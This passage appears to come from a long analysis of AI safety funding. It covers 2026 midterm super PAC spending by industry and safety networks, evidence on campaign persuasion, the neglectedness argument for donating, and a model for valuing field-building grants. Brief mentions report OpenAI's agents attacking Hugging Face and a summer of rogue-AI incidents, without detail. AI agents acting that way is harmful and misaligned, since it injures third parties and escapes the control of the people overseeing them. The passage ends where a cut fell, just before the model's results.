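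This suggests that lawful campaigners for a halt would neither help nor hurt groups that ask for audits, since only their aims are radical. But the participants were members of the public reacting to short descriptions, while Leicht was concerned with officials who can trace the radicals and the moderates to the same funder. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see them as clearly distinct, but he doubts that people would in this case. The experiments don't test that. He proposed instead narrower groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with support for laws against AI-generated child abuse material.

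By November 2026, part of his prediction looked right. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew report that draws on a Politico investigation, attributes the safety side's electoral success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children's online safety and, above all, data centres. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle. Laws that keep data centres out of neighbourhoods, however, do little to stop an AI system from escaping control.

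There is less evidence that popular anger discredited the experts. Candidates who spoke openly about extinction won, as described below. But much of the anger over data centres was local, and safety donors did little to cause it, so this wasn't a clean test of the movement Leicht had warned those donors not to build.

### The campaign against the Trahan–Obernolte draft

By July 2026, Leicht was more worried about money. In *The Flood*, he argued that too much of it would go to a handful of like-minded groups in Washington. By his account, these groups came to dominate because few organisations had credible political staff when Anthropic wanted one to fund, and those that got money gained connections and a track record that helped them raise more. They also kept their promises to earlier allies, so new donors' money went into strategies that those promises had already fixed.

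Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in June. The draft would have *preempted*, or overridden, many state laws. In exchange, it offered federal rules on frontier AI and would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models.

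Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is linked to the Public First network, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht says the ads left out the draft's safety provisions and associated preemption with civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ad ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

The groups' stated reasons were that preemption was unacceptable and that its inclusion showed the industry had captured the process. Leicht thinks they had also made two strategic decisions. One was to wait, because they expected growing public concern to bring a better offer later. The other was to join a very broad alliance to defeat the ban on state laws. That alliance included child-safety groups, unions and populists, who would never trade away state laws for rules aimed at a few frontier developers.

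He doesn't call either decision unreasonable, and he admits that he liked the draft but says it was probably never going to pass. In his view, the lasting harm is that members of Congress who care about AI safety but disagree with the main groups on copyright or privacy now know that proposing a compromise may bring an advertisement like the one against Trahan.

An example with invented numbers shows when opposing the draft would have been worthwhile. Suppose the draft was worth 10 units and had a 10% chance of passing, so killing it lost 1 unit of expected value. If killing it raised the chance of a later law worth 20 units from 30% to 40%, that added 2 units, for a net gain of 1. But if the later law would arrive too late to affect the most dangerous systems, and so was worth only 5 units, the same increase added 0.5 units, for a net loss of 0.5. Advocates who expect such systems within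 a year or two therefore need a better reason to wait than favorable trends in public opinion.

The November results make the case for holding out for a better law look stronger, since Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters were clearly uneasy about AI. But no such law has passed yet, and the harm Leicht describes would be hard to observe, because it consists of compromises that politicians never propose.

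### Who spent what in 2026

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its backers wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), they copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had raised a large fund to punish candidates in both parties who favoured regulation and reward those who didn't. Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Two smaller committees, which Gage calls populist, spent mainly against candidates friendly to the industry.

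| Network | Who pays for it or runs it | Money | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic researchers; undisclosed donors | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
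| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | $1.65 million in new donations announced in October | All 5 general-election targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | $4 million in spending announced | All 6 targets lost |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals and win counts for the two large networks. Gage gives a much smaller figure for all AI-focused super PACs, $72.3 million as of 6 November, with $27.9 million from industry-aligned committees and $44.4 million from safety and populist ones. The figures probably differ mostly because the two sources count different things. Gage uses a tracker that draws its data entirely from federal election filings, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Leading the Future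 also spent over $2 million on Florida's race for governor and funds an advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI. Filings due on 3 December could change the federal count.

Sorting the groups into two sides is also somewhat uncertain, because sources disagree about at least one of them. Gage describes Alliance for a Better Future, which backed three losing Republican Senate candidates, as pro-AI. Miller and Morris, in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, a Financial Times report in Arabic, describe it as a conservative group that supports AI regulation.

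Both large networks claimed success. Public First co-founder Brad Carson called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", while Leading the Future promised to return in 2028.

### Why a winning record says little

A committee's effect is the number of wins it added, which is different from the number of its candidates who won. If candidate *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of winning with the committee's help and *qᵢ* without it, the expected effect is

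(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ).

Leading the Future won with 41 of the 48 candidates it backed, which is unimpressive if most of them were safe, and many were. A committee that backs 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning each and eight with a 50% chance each should expect about 43 wins even if its money does nothing. Leading the Future chose three competitive general-election races and lost them all. In the largest, two of its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

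Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Election results*, by Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, shows the same problem in the primaries. Crypto and AI spenders together got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their dollars were on the winning side, as one would expect if easy races cost little and hard ones cost a lot.

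Public First is a useful comparison because it backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. In the races Gage lists, all of its Democrats won, including Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had led state AI legislation in Colorado and California. Four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and party seems to have mattered more than which AI network backed a candidate.

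The same wave makes the populists' perfect record hard to interpret. Their eleven defeated targets were ten people, because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose opponent received $300,000 in support from Guardrails Alliance. The wave can't explain his defeat, though local issues might.

Opinion was also moving for reasons unrelated to the committees. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who write for the Center for AI Safety, still think it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, because more people named other issues. For example, 74% called the war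 in Iran a crucial or major factor, according to a poll analysis that Kelley quotes in *Weekly Grounding #163*.

How important an issue appears in a poll depends heavily on the question, because a person can call ten issues major factors but has to choose when ranking them. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion column, cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centres came 19th among issues. It also repeats a claim by Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data-centre bans did better than those who supported them. Kovacevich has an interest in the claim, and the two sets of candidates ran in different states.

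Local votes are better evidence of what people want. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

### What the attack on Alex Bores provoked

The best evidence of backlash comes from a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores had written New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep him out of Congress. Public First spent $15 million to support him. Sledge found that this race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks had spent on all the primaries.

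Bores came second in June, so Leading the Future had defeated one author of the law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored it. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that Lasher had not attracted the same attacks and that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The attack also mobilised the other side. In July, groups focused on AI safety had still raised far less than the industry, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By mid-October they were putting in large sums, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and a spokesperson for Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would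 not give again. If the attack on Bores caused Brockman's withdrawal, that alone cost the network about three times what it had spent on the race.

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also give weight to the summer's rogue-AI incidents, which made the network's positions harder to defend. They mention that reporting by their own publication, Transformer, was said to have fuelled the employees' protest. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, so a grant for journalism may have hurt Leading the Future more than millions of dollars of opposing advertisements did, though the claim about the protest comes from Transformer, which benefits from it.

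Safety money provoked opposition too. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* notes that Public First's support led Bores's opponents to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters in a Data for Progress poll said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI political committees. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, but the result gives no indication that voters would view money from Anthropic differently.

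The industry probably suffered more because it was pushing against public opinion. In that case, Leicht's warning to safety donors would become more serious if public opinion turned against their positions, or if they began to push for something voters dislike.

Direct gifts to candidates may provoke less backlash than outside advertising, because candidates control the money and don't have to answer for a clumsy ad that someone else ran. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000 in total. But donors can't expand this giving very far, because each person can give only $3,500 to each candidate per election.

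### Whether advertisements change votes

Campaigns probably don't change many votes in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 field experiments. In these experiments, campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared their choice of candidate with that of voters who weren't contacted. The average effect of contact was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own, mostly on personal contact, and again found an average effect of zero.

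They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to find voters who might change their minds. Contacting voters long before the election also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but it faded by polling day. Persuasion seemed easier in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

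This fits what happened in 2026. Graham lost despite nearly $5 million in spending to support her, and Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make a candidate known. Even with an average estimate of zero, the true effect could be too small to detect but large enough to decide a very close race. The experiments also provide less evidence on television and online advertising than on personal contact.

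Even a persuasive advertisement may do little for AI policy. According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, most of the ads that AI PACs fund never mention AI and are about healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. A candidate who wins on those issues has no particular mandate to regulate AI or to leave it alone.

### What lawmakers did afterwards

The committees may care more about frightening politicians than persuading voters. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out". Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats her comment from WIRED. If that was the plan, a few defeats in November wouldn't prove it had failed, because lawmakers might still have been scared out of introducing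 bills.

The politicians who benefited don't seem to follow their funders' wishes very closely, though. Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race in which Leading the Future spent over $2 million, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails. The network also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It may have backed these candidates because they were likely to win, hoping they would listen to it later.

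More politicians now talk about the most extreme risks. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan called for a ban on superintelligent AI and recursive self-improvement three weeks before he won his Senate seat. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who won re-election to the House, wants Congress to halt the development of advanced AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who warn of human extinction while building bunkers. These public commitments go well beyond disliking data centres. But El-Sayed took his position after the Hugging Face attack and a summer of alarming news, so there is little basis for crediting the super PACs.

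The record on legislation is mixed. Before most of this money was spent, California and New York passed laws on frontier AI that other states have used as models, and the Senate defeated the ban on state regulation. But the White House spent a year quashing Republican states' plans to pass AI safety laws, according to the Financial Times report that Kelley quotes. The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so the election hasn't yet produced any laws.

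Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A federal bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that wants Congress to do nothing can lose many elections and still succeed. Because a bill will probably need votes from both parties, Public First's losses among Republicans may matter more to its cause than its wins among Democrats.

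### Donors without names

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* traced at least $5.5 million from Public First Action to the network's super PACs. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to. Its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had barred its money from being used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Axios's report on the July filings shows that the nonprofit gave one of the super PACs nearly $10 million more during the reporting period.

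Anthropic's condition has less effect than it appears to, because displacement can also happen within a single organisation. If the company pays for the nonprofit's research and lobbying, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

The network campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, so keeping its own donors secret looks bad. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave it $500,000, answered that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is legal and common in Washington, and the industry's Build American AI also keeps its donors' names private. One can also argue that a hidden flaw in an AI system could do far more harm than an anonymous donor.

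None of this answers Leicht's point that officials discount advice once they trace it to a large funder. Even a standard arrangement can damage the credibility of people whose influence depends on seeming disinterested. But openness also has drawbacks. OpenAI's employees knew whom to pressure because Leading the Future had named its donors. A safety donor whose colleagues might object has a similar reason to stay anonymous, but the whole network suffers if a journalist finds the name.

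### What each theory should take from the elections

Supporters of the regulation theory have the most reason to be pleased. Rutinel and Wiener will bring experience of writing AI laws to Congress, and the industry's attempt to scare legislators seems to have failed for now. But this theory depends on passing laws, which will probably require votes from both parties. On the evidence so far, the next dollar would do more good if spent on building support among Republicans, or on helping to write a bill that could get 60 votes in the Senate, than on a Democratic candidate's advertising. The campaign against Trahan's draft counts as a success only if a better bill passes in time.

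People who hold the developer-led theory have more reason to worry. They want rules that let careful companies compete, and Anthropic paid for much of the campaign on that understanding. But the populists who shared in the victory want to make AI-industry money politically toxic, including Anthropic's. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, has promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires" without exempting the cautious ones. Restrictions on data centres could also slow every American developer while rivals abroad continue. Under this theory, a campaign can elect all its candidates and still do harm if it strengthens allies who don't distinguish between careful and careless companies.

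For supporters of a halt, the important change is that a candidate can call for a ban on superintelligence and win a Senate seat. The big committees deserve little credit, since none campaigned for a halt and most of their advertisements weren't about AI. Public alarm followed real incidents and warnings from people inside the companies, which suggests paying for staff who can explain such events to lawmakers soon after they happen. Wins on data centres are of doubtful value to these supporters. They may slow construction in some places, but they don't bring a treaty closer, and a politician who has delivered such a win may feel he has dealt with AI.

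## Neglectedness as a reason to give

Many people started giving to AI safety or working in it because they thought the problem might be enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. That argument doesn't depend on any of the three theories. In 2022 the field employed about 400 people. It is now much larger and better funded, so donors can't simply repeat the argument.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

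80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, popularised the usual formula:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness.

| Factor | Units | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | The value of solving a little more of the problem |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | How much more of the problem 1% more resources would solve |
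| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | How much a dollar adds to what the problem already gets |

Multiplying the three cancels the middle units and leaves good done per extra dollar.

The last factor is plain arithmetic. If a problem already gets R dollars, one more dollar raises its resources by the fraction 1/R. The good done per dollar falls in the same proportion only if the other two factors stay constant as R grows. Importance does if each percentage point of the problem is worth the same, and tractability does if returns are logarithmic. Let S be the share of the problem solved, and let k and c be constants. Then

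S = k ln R + c, so dS/dR = k/R.

If the share of a problem solved rises with the logarithm of R, the resources spent on it, then each doubling of resources solves the same share, whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. If solving the whole problem is worth U, the next dollar does U × k/R of good, where k is a constant that sets how much each doubling solves. The logarithmic assumption is plausible where donors fund the best projects first. It can't hold at every level of spending, because ln R falls without limit as R approaches zero and rises without limit as R grows, while the share solved must stay between 0% and 100%.

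Suppose each doubling of a field's annual funding solves 2% of a problem, and funding grows from $100 million to $1 billion a year. That is about 3.3 doublings, which solve roughly 6.6% of the problem. An extra $1 million would have solved about 0.029% of the problem at the start, but would solve about 0.0029% at the end. The next dollar therefore does a tenth as much good, unless the problem has become more important or more tractable. If it is now three times as important and three times as tractable, the next dollar does nine-tenths as much good as before.

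Only a real change in the problem, not a new estimate of it, can make up for the field's growth. Someone who learns in 2026 that the danger was always five times what they thought should value both early dollars and today's more highly, so an early dollar is still worth ten times as much as one given today. The problem has changed in some ways. For example, researchers can now study deception in models that didn't exist in 2018.

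### How funders and career advisers have used the argument

In 2020, 80,000 Hours estimated quality-adjusted spending on AI safety at tens of millions of dollars a year. The field looked like an extraordinary opportunity because this sum was so small relative to a possible threat to everyone alive. In 2025, 80,000 Hours made the arrival of human-level AI its main focus, largely because it expected this to happen soon. The field was no longer tiny by then, so the decision relied more on importance than on neglectedness.

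Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, now makes a similar case. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its CEO, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) that his colleagues took up AI about ten years ago because they saw a low probability of a very big outcome. He still cites neglectedness for other causes, calling farm animal welfare "really neglected" and saying Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because it is "not as neglected". For AI safety, he argued that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves, so philanthropists should pay for technical expertise before regulators are ready.

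Smith asked whether organisations such as Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and helped analyse the attack on Hugging Face the next summer, would exist without philanthropy. Berger said they clearly wouldn't. He was defending his own organisation's funding decisions, but the claim is plausible because government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. It is a better argument than the field's low total funding, because it explains why nobody else would have paid for this work.

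Career advice has become more complicated too. In late 2025, MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, which made hiring extremely selective and kept promising candidates out. They also said AI automation was raising the bar further. A newcomer who hears that only about a thousand people work on the problem may conclude that the field badly needs them, and then fail to find a job. R is different for money and for supervisors, and it is much smaller for supervisors relative to what the field needs.

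### Spending and staff by type of work

The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. If the forecasts are right and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 does less than a third as much good as one in 2025.

The bulletin doesn't divide the money by type of work, and nobody else seems to have done this well. One independent count of published grants up to mid-2026 totals about $764 million, of which $326 million went to fieldbuilding, including large government programmes. For 2023, it lists $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance. But it includes only about $335 million from all sources since the start of 2024, while Coefficient alone reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025, so its split between types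 of work could be badly wrong.

Staff numbers are somewhat better. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organisations with an estimate of the full-time staff at each. Adding up its rows by category gives these totals:

| Type of work | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|
| General or mixed technical research and training | about 210 |
| Interpretability | about 120 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | about 100 |
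| Safety of language models | about 80 |
| Other technical work, including theory | about 110 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Non-technical research and forecasting | 181 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Support for whistleblowers and monitoring of companies | 6 |

The total is about 1,100 staff. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year, and another version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the growth of non-technical staff at about 30%. Funding has grown much faster. Dividing the bulletin's funding totals by the number of staff gives about $0.5 million per person in 2025 and, if staff grew by a quarter, about $1.3 million in 2026. The ratio is crude, because some grants run for several years or pay for computing power, and funders don't pay government staff. But it fits what MATS heard about which resource is scarce.

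The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and leaves out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. A reader who is one of these academics thought the omission was the larger problem. The compiler used an AI research tool to find the organisations, then visited their websites and often guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety.

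### The expected wave of AI wealth

Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, the equivalent of four or five Gates Foundations. He took the estimate from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The estimate assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public as planned and that the new donors spend 10% of those assets each year. The $40 billion covers every cause, and nobody knows what share would go to AI safety.

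By December 2026, half of the first condition had come true. Anthropic had listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL reports that the 80% of their equity its seven founders had promised to give away was worth $112 billion at the listing price. OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing ten days after Smith's interview appeared, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It still hoped to list in 2027, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) describes slow sales and a reduced target for its valuation. These setbacks matter a great deal because Berger thinks roughly half of the new money is associated with the OpenAI Foundation.

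The spending rate is more doubtful. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich tells Berger that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. He worries that advisers will steer new donors into *donor-advised funds*, accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replies that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich roughly accepts that figure but points out that nobody publishes payouts for each fund, so some donors may leave their money there for a lifetime.

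| Share of $370 billion spent each year | Annual giving |
|---|---|
| 1.5%, the top of Reich's historical range | $5.6 billion |
| 5%, the minimum for a private foundation | $18.5 billion |
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because Reich seems to be describing gifts as a share of a donor's total wealth, while the $370 billion is only the part meant for charity. He also gives a reason why the total could exceed $40 billion. Donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money for later. Berger himself warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests, though he expects historically large increases in giving for AI safety.

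If a tenth of $40 billion went to AI safety, annual spending would rise from $1.8 billion to $5.8 billion. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar given then would do about a third as much good as one given in 2026, which makes early giving more attractive. Berger says Coefficient wants to spend faster partly because of the coming money.

### When AI safety would stop being neglected

In 2023, after several well-informed people had suggested that AI safety was no longer neglected, others in the field tried to describe what that would look like. One compared it to the effort against climate change or the American effort to deter a war over Taiwan. In that case, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and law alone, and many more would help without thinking of their jobs as altruistic. By that standard, AI safety, at $1.8 billion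 a year, is still extremely neglected.

Donors need a lower bar, since they are choosing between causes. They should be indifferent between AI safety and another problem when the next dollar does equal good in each, which under logarithmic returns happens when

R₁ = R₂ × (U₁k₁ ÷ U₂k₂).

One participant compared AI safety with work on the risk of a pandemic that could end civilisation, on which people were spending about $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality. If AI safety is ten times as good an opportunity on importance and tractability combined, the next dollar does more good there until spending on it reaches $10 billion a year. If it is a hundred times as good, the threshold is $100 billion. Someone who thought it only 1.5 times as good would already give to pandemic work instead, assuming the pandemic figure is still about right.

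Public attention shouldn't count towards R. Another participant noted that Covid made pandemics the most famous problem in the world, yet Congress still rejected a fairly good plan to prevent the next one. Voters can likewise be uneasy about AI without anyone funding research or drafting a bill.

### Why neglect can't tell a donor whether work helps

In the expression U × k/R, U and R are positive, so the result is negative only if k is. If more resources make the problem worse, k is negative, and a smaller R means more harm per dollar. Neglectedness therefore affects the size of an effect but cannot show whether it is good or bad.

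In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI when few philanthropists were paying anyone to build very capable AI safely. The money would have mattered less in a crowded field, so people who thought the grant would make OpenAI more careful had reason to expect a lot of good from it. For the same reason, people who think it sped up a dangerous race should conclude that the lack of other funders made the harm worse.

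Work can also be neglected because it is useless. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written after several weeks of mapping the field for MATS, mentions a four-person group offering Buddhist insights for AI development and asks whether the field also needs astrological ones. It admits that this dismissal may be unfair. Astrology for AI must be among the most neglected work in the field, so someone who looked only at R would rank it near the top.

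Other funders' refusals are evidence about a project's value. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Whoever does will see that no one else is funding the area and may take that as encouragement. Before relying on neglectedness, a donor should be able to explain why others stayed away. Berger explains the neglect of malaria vaccines by two facts that don't suggest the vaccines are ineffective. The people who would benefit can't vote in American elections, and they have too little money to interest drug companies.

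### Work that pays off only past a threshold

If returns are logarithmic, the first dollar given to a cause does the most good. Passing a law is different, because a campaign fails if it wins only 55 of the 60 Senate votes it needs. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of success with $10 million, 4% with $20 million, 30% with $30 million and 60% with $40 million. The first $10 million adds 1 percentage point and the fourth adds 30. A donor who always chooses the least crowded cause would leave this one just as additional money began to make a large difference, and a donor who gives the first $10 million without knowing whether others will follow can count on only a 1-point increase.

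The California legislature passed SB 1047, an AI bill, but the governor vetoed it. Michael Dickens, who surveyed AI safety advocacy for the research group Rethink Priorities, takes this as a sign that a win isn't far off. He may be right, though the veto could also mean that the last step is much harder than the others. His reading makes further money look more valuable because others had already spent so much.

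Research groups can have thresholds too. Three junior researchers without a supervisor may produce almost nothing, but hiring one senior person could make all three productive. In that case, funding the fourth salary does more good than funding the first three combined.

### Where the field begins and ends

R depends on what counts as AI safety, and people who are trying to be accurate can disagree about that. In 2023 one person counted about $65 million of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants as AI safety. A member of its staff preferred $115 million, because he included three-quarters of the money tagged for AI safety or for building the wider community concerned with the far future. *Research notes* estimates that 10% to 25% of the work of one programme for young researchers concerned AI, since the programme also covers biosecurity, climate and global health. It also reports that one man was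 listed in a senior position at four organisations.

When a method succeeds, people may also stop counting it as AI safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from safety research and became ordinary industrial practice. By one count, papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and most people would no longer call all of that work AI safety. If each method stops being counted once companies adopt it, R will look small however much the field grows.

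A donor can define a problem widely or narrowly but has to use the same definition when measuring its importance and its resources. Suppose a problem worth 100 units gets $1 billion, divided equally among ten kinds of work that matter equally. The ratio of value to money is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 units per million dollars. An advocate for one kind of work might divide the full 100 units by the $100 million that work gets, and arrive at a ratio of 1. That is ten times too high because it counts the value of all ten kinds of work but the money for only one. The correct ratio is 10 ÷ 100, which is again 0.1.

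People who hold different strategic theories will count different work toward R, even if they are careful. Under the developer-led theory, R includes safety research inside the companies. The *Field growth analysis* lists only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, so the true R may be much higher than the published one. A supporter of regulation would count mainly the 489 people in governance, policy research and advocacy. A halt campaigner who doesn't count research inside companies, and perhaps not audits either, might count the 35 staff of Pause AI, ControlAI and MIRI's advocacy team. The campaigner and a company researcher can therefore disagree about whether almost nobody works on the problem without either being wrong, because they mean different work by "the problem".

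### Whether advocacy is more neglected than research

Dickens argues that policy advocacy is considerably more neglected than either technical or policy research, though he admits that he made no serious attempt to measure this. According to the summary of his survey, getting safety proposals implemented receives less than 10% as much money as research. He also cites an estimate that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates three to one.

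The staff list supports him, since its 79 advocates make up only about one in fourteen of the people in the field. But the list leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had 34 employees by spring 2026 and probably spent more than $20 million a year, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which had nine. Adding them raises the number of advocates by more than half, to 122, which is still only about a tenth of the total.

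The Public First network's election money, $63 million or more, was very large for advocacy but only about 3.5% of what the field's funders expected to give in 2026. It went mainly to campaigns for and against candidates, while Dickens's priorities were talking to policymakers about extinction and drafting legislation to prevent it. That work may be about as neglected as before. So he is probably right about relative neglect, though it now varies a lot within advocacy.

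Neglect alone doesn't mean the next dollar should go to advocates, and Dickens gives other reasons. He thinks policy research works best when there is plenty of time, which there probably isn't, and that its returns are diminishing now that people have some idea of what rules to write. His earlier research found that peaceful protests increased public support, so he infers that tamer kinds of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, though he has no direct evidence. He is most troubled that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why.

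He also believes that much past advocacy backfired, because telling people how important AI would be encouraged them to build it. If so, AI advocacy was most neglected in the years when it did the most harm per dollar. He proposes that advocates talk about the danger of AI and not about its importance. Whether an audience will hear only the message about danger affects k, but it doesn't depend on the number of advocates.

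Wei Dai's illegible problems, which leaders can't readily understand, are probably even more neglected. Funders are likely to overlook them for the same reason leaders do. The staff list has no category for them. The closest categories are abstract theories of rational agents, other theoretical research, the learning of human values and the danger of locking in bad institutions, and together they include about 17 of some 620 technical staff.

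These problems are obscure, which keeps money away and also makes grantmaking harder, because an outsider can't easily tell an important but poorly understood problem from a confused idea. Dai's advice to explain such problems before trying to solve them partly addresses this. A small grant to explain a problem can be worth making even when a large grant to solve it isn't, because the funder can then see whether capable researchers choose to work on the problem once they understand it.

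## Estimating the effect of a single grant

A funder weighing one application can build a numerical model of what the money will do, score the application against written criteria, ask experts, or look at how similar grants turned out. AI safety funders do some of each, mostly in private. The most detailed public example is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned in 2023 to compare programmes that draw people into safety research.

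### A model of field-building programmes

The models measure benefit in *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs). One QARY is what a research scientist of average ability in machine learning produces in a year of full-time work today, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. Each participant in a programme yields

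QARYs = e × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) s(t) dt,

with the integral running over the 60 years after the programme starts. Here e is a weight for the kind of researcher and a is ability. The other terms change over time: h is the time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity, d a discount for later work, and s the chance that the person is still in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

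Suppose a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists, and each permanently moves 1% of their research from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness. Without discounts, each scientist adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

The full models add many judgements. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model, counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Each year of delay takes 20% off the value of research. These are some of the results:

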